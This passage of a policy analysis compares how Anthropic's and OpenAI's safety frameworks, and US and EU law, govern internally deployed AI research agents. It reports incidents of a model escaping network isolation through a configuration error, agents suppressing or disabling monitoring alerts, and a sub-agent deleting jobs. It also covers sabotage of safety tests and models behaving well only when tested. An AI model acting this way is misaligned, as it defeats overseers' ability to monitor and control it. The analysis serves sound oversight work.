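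When OpenAI limited where Astra could run and which tools it could use, researchers could move their work to other models that were still allowed to act. An oracle restriction would ban all of a company's models from acting, so researchers would have no other agents to use. They could still keep the processors busy with experiments they ran themselves, so the total computing power they used could stay the same even though their work had slowed.

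The August data also cover model training, whereas an answers-only rule for staff would mainly affect how researchers use models. OpenAI's researchers were still using agents heavily in mid-August, while the restrictions on Astra were in force.

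## How company safety frameworks govern internal agents

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because the model might have crossed a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, to the safeguards a company will require. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to follow one. Four more joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in 2025.

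Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a good deal about their internal agents, which they govern under quite different documents. The rules below may not apply at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, which set their own terms. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, a month before the company launched its Codex agent. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026. In August, it announced that it would revise the framework.

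| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover models used only internally? | Yes, if they add significantly to the risks already reported, and always if they do large-scale, fully autonomous research | Yes, if a significant agent substantially advances the capability frontier |
| What is the threshold for automated AI research? | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research |
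| What must happen before internal use? | No fixed test; a published analysis may come later | Capability tests and, for models rated High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group |
| Does it limit agents' permissions? | It sets no fixed limits | It sets no fixed limits, but lists restricted permissions as one possible safeguard |
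| May duties be relaxed if a rival goes ahead? | The strictest duties apply only in certain competitive situations | Yes, on three conditions |

### What counts as automated AI research

Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed in either of two cases, one of which is that its models could do the work of its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. For a researcher who costs $300,000 a year, that limit would be $1.5 million a year.

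In the second case, the rate of AI progress doubles. It must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

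Anthropic has revised this definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February. The April revision clarified that the definition refers to progress, not productivity, because readers had told the company that the text allowed both interpretations (Anthropic, 2026). The July revision excluded cases in which progress is level or slowing but would be far slower without AI, because that trend might continue.

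This definition can miss a large contribution from agents. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall to half its old rate without agents, and agents bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without them, but the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have been in a milder version of this situation in September, when it reported no sustained doubling but called AI a key factor in maintaining its pace. The definition suits its stated purpose of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but it is a poor guide to how much a company depends on its agents.

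A separate threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge their safety.

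From March 2025, Anthropic's policy included a lower threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the July version has no entry-level threshold. A critic could reasonably object that the company dropped the threshold as its models approached it. In Anthropic's defence, the threshold for sabotage applies as soon as the danger is plausible, which may be well before a model can replace an entry-level researcher.

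OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

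OpenAI's speed test is more demanding than Anthropic's. It requires a fivefold speedup, from twenty weeks per model generation to four. A company that cut the time to eight weeks would be moving 2.5 times as fast, which could meet Anthropic's test of doubled progress but not OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, and OpenAI could still rate a model that produced this smaller speedup Critical for being a superhuman researcher.

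OpenAI sets no test score for either of its levels. The automated research intern that the company says it achieved in September sounds close to the High level. But in October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, which would be a poor record for a mid-career engineer. Careful people could disagree, based on the same data, about whether OpenAI had reached the High level.

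### Before staff start to use a model

OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Before deploying such an agent, OpenAI runs automated capability tests and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the agent has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. A model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards in place before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development.

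OpenAI's requirements depend on which threshold a model has crossed. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, such as protection against theft and tampering. It requires safeguards against a misaligned model in "large-scale internal deployment" when the model is rated High in cybersecurity. An agent that greatly speeds up AI research could therefore trigger fewer requirements than one that is good at breaking into computers.

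*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered such safeguards. It also objected that OpenAI didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI also has a second, less definite route to the same safeguards, listing a report on misalignment as a potential response when a model is High in any tracked category and can carry out a long, harmful sequence of actions without direction.

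The cybersecurity rule applied by July 2026, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High in that category. After OpenAI's models breached outside systems, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the required internal safeguards. This is hard for outsiders to settle because the framework doesn't define "large-scale" and lets OpenAI choose among several kinds of safeguard and decide for itself whether they are good enough.

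Anthropic's policy does not require any particular test before staff can use a model, though the company may well run tests anyway. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Most of the policy's specific duties concern what Anthropic must explain afterwards.

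The policy guarantees coverage for internal models that do "large-scale, fully autonomous research". That wording may exclude most of today's agents. On Anthropic's index, no area of research had reached full autonomy in August 2026, though Claude was leading a quarter of the work. Agents that still receive some human direction are covered only if Anthropic decides that they significantly increase the risks.

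### From first internal use to release

Anthropic's research staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the company polled them about how the model affected their output. The dates below are invented to show how the July version of the policy would apply to a similar model.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a risk report on 1 July, and staff begin using a new model on 1 August. On 10 August, the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment than any it has analysed publicly. It then has thirty days, until 9 September, to publish an analysis. The thirty days run from that determination, not from when staff first use the model, so if the company reached the same conclusion on 10 October instead, the deadline would be 9 November.

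The next full report is due three to six months after the last, between 1 October and 1 January. It describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a coverage date up to thirty days before publication. A report published on 1 October could have a coverage date of 1 September and leave out a model that staff began to use the next day. That model might not appear in a full report until the following April, unless Anthropic judged it risky enough for a separate analysis. Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of any significantly more capable model it released to the public in the meantime.

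If Anthropic starts using a covered model between reports, it must eventually explain that decision and consider whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This gives the company a reason to keep good records, but it does nothing to prevent harm during the first weeks of use, when users know least about the model.

OpenAI's safety framework affected one model, Astra, before its release. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. The 2025 version was still in place on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level.

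On 18 August OpenAI described its stricter safeguards and promised to build them into a future version of the framework. On 1 September it formally gave Astra a Critical rating, its first for any model, and began releasing the model within days.

Astra went from a preliminary warning to a formal rating in twenty-five days. OpenAI wrote the missing standard during that time, judged that Astra met it, and proceeded. The delays and costs were real, and a company without a framework might have changed less. But when a rule requires a company to stop until it has specified safeguards, the company can end the stop itself by specifying them.

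In a further incident on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but it also reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, which fits an eleven-day stop from 20 September.

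The framework did not clearly require this stop. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI commits only to checking the information and reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient when it finds evidence that one isn't working. Its practice in 2026 has therefore been stricter than its written policy in at least one respect, which is good for safety but makes the policy a less reliable guide to what OpenAI will do next time.

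### Risk reports

Anthropic explains its decisions mainly through risk reports. A risk report covers the company's models together, whereas a system card describes one model at release. It estimates the danger that remains after the company's safeguards. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must describe what the models can do and tend to do, what protections it has in place, and how well they work. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

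Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must also either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy departures. For example, if Anthropic reported that its clusters block outbound traffic by default, it could later relax that rule, but it would have to disclose the change if it was noteworthy and try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The policy can therefore constrain agents' permissions indirectly, even though it sets none itself.

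Experts at Anthropic write the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any plans that depend on it. They share the result with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted text, so many people inside Anthropic could criticise a misleading public version. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises in the policy to protect them from retaliation.

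Anthropic can remove details from the public version of a report to protect trade secrets, privacy, public safety or its legal position, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. An outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Together they must see every section, and they must publish their findings, but they can't stop a deployment.

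### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

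These findings are less contradictory than they may seem. If a model can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, the risk is low even if it is misaligned, so a weak argument about its intentions does little harm. Under Anthropic's policy, an early argument for safety may be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations", but Anthropic expects monitoring, restrictions and evidence about a model's behaviour to carry more weight as the risk grows.

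This kind of reassurance is temporary. METR's agreement rests mostly on limits in what the models can do. Anthropic is trying to make its models better at long, independent research, and the abilities this requires would remove those limits. Anthropic would then have to rely on the other parts of its argument, which METR found weak. Nobody knows how soon this will happen, partly because, in METR's view, Anthropic's methods would probably not reveal the change.

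Anthropic foresees that by the time models cross its threshold for automated research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk reports. Its policy therefore recommends examining whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Ordinary review by colleagues won't be enough if they rely on the same models.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries make safety cases before operating aircraft or nuclear plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to make one for developing or deploying their systems, and noted that it could also inform decisions about internal use.

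For a research agent, the main claim might be that it can't secretly weaken the safety tests for its successor. One argument could be that the agent has no permission to edit the tests, backed by the results of the security team's attempted break-in. Another could be that a monitor would notice any attempt to weaken them, backed by trials in which people simulated sabotage. A reviewer can then challenge each argument separately.

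The reviewer also has to check whether the arguments could fail together. If two protections each have a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But if the agent can reach a shared service that controls both the test files and the monitor, one break-in defeats both, and the chance that both fail may be close to one in ten. OpenAI seems to have had this sort of weakness in mind when it removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment in August.

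On 28 September 2026, during the eleven-day stop, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

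A safety case comes before a particular step, so a bad one can delay that step, while a risk report may describe months of past use. But OpenAI's September guidelines are about training, and a convincing case for continuing a training run doesn't establish that the finished model should have an employee's credentials. The outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November will also examine internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

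### How much room the frameworks leave for agents' permissions

OpenAI's framework groups protections against a misaligned model under five claims:

1. The model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
2. It has good values and applies them in new situations.
3. It follows instructions that rule out the harm.
4. People and other AI systems would detect and stop the harm.
5. It lacks the access it would need.

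OpenAI can rely on one or more of these claims, as long as together they cover every plausible route to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the fifth claim, OpenAI mentions limits on internet access, tools, credentials, files and the ability to keep information between sessions. It could apply all of these limits to a research agent, or none if it considered the other protections strong enough.

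OpenAI applies a general security rule of least privilege to High models, with access based on "job functions" and regular reviews. The wording fits employees better than agents, which may need far less access than the engineer whose login they use.

The fourth claim includes an option to require human approval of an agent's actions. OpenAI suggests supporting it with studies showing that suitably expert users reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a plainly dangerous command, suggests this standard would be hard to meet. People would probably do better with a monitor's warnings, which are rarer and more alarming than routine prompts, but OpenAI would have to test that. The monitor it introduced in July for its long-running model pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the model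 continue if the alarm seems false but also has an interest in getting the task finished.

As of late 2026, OpenAI limits its models' permissions most during training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, describes containing models in sandboxes during research, then testing their alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour once staff begin to use them. IT之家 reports that frontier training environments have no live internet connection. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point and relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

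This sequence makes some sense, because a model in the middle of training has had the fewest safety checks and can be rewarded for behaviour that nobody intended. But it means permissions expand just as the model starts to do real research, so the monitoring has to work quickly. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within thirty minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another thirty minutes that it was a false alarm. By November, the company could stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August targets still apply, that order could come up to an hour after detection, and an agent with cluster access can delete many jobs in that time.

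Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its recommendations for high-stakes systems include internal compartments, restrictions on models, and code review to prevent "excessive sabotage opportunities". At the threshold for automated research, it recommends controls that could bind every insider, including the company's chief executive. These recommendations are the policy's clearest references to limiting access, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

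Anthropic's own plans lean towards observation. It intends to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which central logs cover all critical AI development and AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Better logs would help with cases like the unmonitored sub-agent that deleted a large number of jobs, but they could have stopped it only if a person or system had read them in time.

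### When a rival goes ahead

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy promised to stop development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research.

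The July version replaces that promise with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This duty lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it meets or exceeds their standard.

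In a third scenario, a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. In that case, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

None of the commitments to delay applies in the situation that worries most people, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, and would "strongly consider" doing so to improve safety, but the policy doesn't require it to. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, it must explain the comparison, describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, and get both the board and the trust to approve the risk report. The policy doesn't require them to approve risk reports in any other case.

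OpenAI's duties under its framework don't normally depend on what rivals do, but it may lower its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

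Both clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what is already there. This idea is easiest to defend for misuse, because a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm if anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model. It is much weaker for internal agents, because a careless agent at another company doesn't make OpenAI's clusters safer, and an OpenAI agent that sabotages its successor does the same damage whatever competitors do. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the condition about overall risk could be used to reject the marginal risk argument where it doesn't apply.

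Evidence about internal agents is also harder to find, because outsiders can test a competitor's public model but the permissions of its internal agents are mostly secret. OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's research agents lacked safeguards, which makes its clause difficult to use as an excuse. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is also unlikely to take effect, because the company would struggle to show that all its competitors had good safeguards.

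OpenAI has since asked for common rules. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), on 30 November 2026 it called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. The first criterion would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. If every company had to meet this criterion, OpenAI and Anthropic would not need their clauses about careless rivals.

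### No fallback to question answering

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists question-answering-only use as a fallback for a model that is too dangerous to run as an agent. OpenAI's framework provides for use with sufficient safeguards and, at the Critical level, for a halt until the company has specified them. Anthropic's policy provides for delaying or pausing development and deployment. No threshold in either document automatically restricts a model to answering questions, though a developer could come close to that under either one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can recommend "alternative deployment conditions", and removing every tool would be an extreme form of the restricted permissions in the framework's list of safeguards.

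OpenAI's actions fit the same pattern. After the July breach, it briefly limited the models on its research clusters to little more than question answering, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It treated the July limits as an emergency measure and did not adopt them as a regular stage between full use and a halt.

With a written fallback, engineers could prepare a text-only version of their tools in advance, and researchers could keep asking a suspect model questions while others investigated it. A company might also act sooner if it had a less disruptive option than a complete stop. The fallback would be a bad choice, however, if the model deceived or manipulated people, because its answers would still reach them.

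### Governing by safeguards or by access

Both frameworks rely mainly on safeguards. The company gives an agent the access it needs for useful work and tries to make sure it behaves well or someone catches it when it doesn't. The main advantage is that research can continue, and monitoring costs far less than having people run every experiment. OpenAI also argues that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

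Fixed limits on access can also become outdated. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid, and now sets out what a developer must be able to argue. A rule that bans internet access might block a harmless software update while allowing an agent to rewrite the test used to decide whether its successor is safe. Access limits can fail as well. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models, and a single configuration error caused the September incident.

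The argument for governing agents by limiting their access is that access is easier to verify than the reliability of monitoring. An auditor can determine whether an agent holds a credential without knowing anything about the model's goals. It is much harder to establish whether a monitor would catch a clever and patient saboteur, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods show. The difference grows if models learn to recognise tests, because a model could then mislead its evaluators by behaving well throughout an evaluation, but it would still lack any password it had not been given.

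Companies already apply this reasoning to their employees. In non-binding security plans from October 2024, Anthropic proposed temporary access to model weights with the smallest possible set of permissions, and research tools that would not expose the weights directly. These measures would limit engineers' access in advance instead of relying on finding the dishonest ones afterwards. There is no obvious reason to trust an agent more than an engineer, since the agent works faster and its motives are less well understood.

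Competition makes access limits hard to maintain, though. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz expects people to undo any restrictions that keep AI a mere tool, and to take humans out of the loop as soon as they no longer contribute. Safeguards face the same pressure, since monitors can also slow researchers down. But a monitor that adds a fifth to the computing bill is easier to defend than a rule that makes hundreds of short experiments wait for a person.

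The two approaches fail in different ways, so a company gains most by combining them where a failure would be hardest to reverse. An agent that tunes small models doesn't need to edit its own monitor, change the safety tests for its successor or copy finished weights. Removing those permissions would slow research only slightly, and would still help if the company had misjudged the agent's intentions. Both frameworks allow such limits, but neither lists permissions that no research agent may hold. Under both, the executives who decide whether an agent is safe enough are also responsible for the pace of the company's research.

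## What law and outside reviewers require

Executives at frontier developers decide what their research agents may do, but governments have begun to require them to explain some of those decisions. New laws in California, New York and the EU are mostly about assessing and reporting risk. None lists files an internal agent may not open or commands it may not run. Older, more general laws still apply, and California is now using two of them against OpenAI.

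| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for internal agents | Does it limit permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published framework, regular risk summaries to the state, incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Became law in December 2025 | Nearly the same duties, plus registration | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 | Assessing and reducing serious risks; coverage of internal-only models is in dispute | No fixed limits; developers choose their safeguards |
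| White House accord | Voluntary; dates from 29 September 2026 | Monitoring and an outside auditor | No |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A bill, not a law | Handing over code, data and model weights on request | No |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Began on 16 November 2026; no ruling | Possible court order on monitoring and secure testing | It could, if the state wins |

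### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review their risk assessments as part of any decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. They must send a summary of these assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set out in writing. They have 15 days to report a critical safety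 incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer does not need the state's approval for the permissions it gives its agents. It could report that its agents start jobs on the main cluster with engineers' credentials, and these duties would not require it to change that. SB 53 can still affect permissions indirectly, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about compliance. A company that promised in its framework to keep agents away from model weights would risk a fine if it falsely claimed to have done so. The fine is small for a large developer. At October's rates, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use used $1 million of inference in about 44 days.

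*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares American and European rules, shows that the provisions on internal use in New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical to SB 53's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents, and large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. But RAISE lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

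Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Developers must therefore publish a transparency report when they release a model, but they send summaries of internal risk to the state confidentially. Neither law defines "extensively". If forty researchers use an unreleased model to run ten thousand agents overnight, the use is extensive by computing power but perhaps not by number of users, and the company is the first to judge which measure matters.

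### Whether the EU Act covers a model that nobody can buy

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model "on the market". It is not obvious that a developer does this by running a model on its own cluster. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question.

The argument that the Act covers unreleased models starts from its rules on AI systems, which also apply when a provider puts a system "into service" for its own use. A research agent combines a model with tools and access, so it is arguably a system. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a developer that connects an unreleased model to its internal tools brings the model under the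 Act.

The same recital also supports the opposite view. It excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to use this exclusion for agents that help build the models they sell, though it might cover an agent that only sorts invoices.

Developers can also appeal to two exemptions for research. The first covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that an agent already doing a company's work is past that stage. The second covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, which Kwon and Casper take to mean systems such as models that safety researchers create in order to study them. An agent that speeds up commercial model development would not qualify.

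The Act refers to own use in the EU, so a developer whose staff and agents are all in California can also argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU. A provision that Pistillo examines covers systems whose output is used in the EU, and it might weaken that argument.

These arguments matter most for models that a company has not released, since a model sold in Europe is already on the market. Developers that sign the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as one source of such risk. Signatories must also report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

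The Code comes closer than the American laws to regulating a model's permissions, because a signatory may have to update its report when it gives a model access to more tools. But the developer defines its own risk levels, decides whether a change is large enough to matter and chooses the safeguards. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures, without the detailed results they would get for a model on the market.

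### What regulators cannot see

Even where a law clearly covers internal use, an assessment can go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, although the company considered each change too small to report. A public release is an obvious time for regulators to check a model, but an internal model may move gradually from experiments into daily work with no such point.

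Regulators also know little about internal systems because no customers or outside researchers use them and report their faults. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent technical means of checking the summaries. New York's register lists developers but not their internal systems.

Employees could fill some of this gap, but Kwon and Casper note that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that an agent has switched off a monitor may not be protected.

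The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government much deeper access. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and evaluators would look for scheming and loss of control. But officials can request material only from companies they know to be covered. The bill would bar a company that does not cooperate from deploying its model. It defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so a company that used its model only internally could refuse without triggering the ban. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

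Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. That would make a system's permissions legally important without banning any. Regulators would still have to trust the company's description of its own systems. A limit on total computation would be easier to verify, but under it a million harmless requests would count for more than one dangerous command.

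### The White House accord and its auditors

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says the steps are voluntary and the accord is a sign that no government regulation is coming for now.

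On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before it's clear what the auditors should check. The accord sets no limits on agents' access, but the standards could, since access rules are a common internal control.

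Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential, but do not require any developer to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an auditor may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Newsom then issued an order that moves some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

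### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported the filing.

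According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made extensive efforts to understand and fix it.

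California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

A court order could affect research agents more than any fine would. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order on testing environments could limit which networks and systems an agent can reach, and OpenAI could not relax those limits to keep up with a competitor. The order would apply only to OpenAI, which may win or settle before a court issues one.

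### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers used to work mostly with finished models. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, argued in September that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine training records and agents' everyday behaviour.

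Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised such evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies' arrangements are quite different. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers at Anthropic, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November, each covering a particular set of questions.

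| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each assessment; no access to internal Slack |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
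| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand; METR can publicly dispute them | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Funding | Nonprofits are to use their own money | OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for testing |

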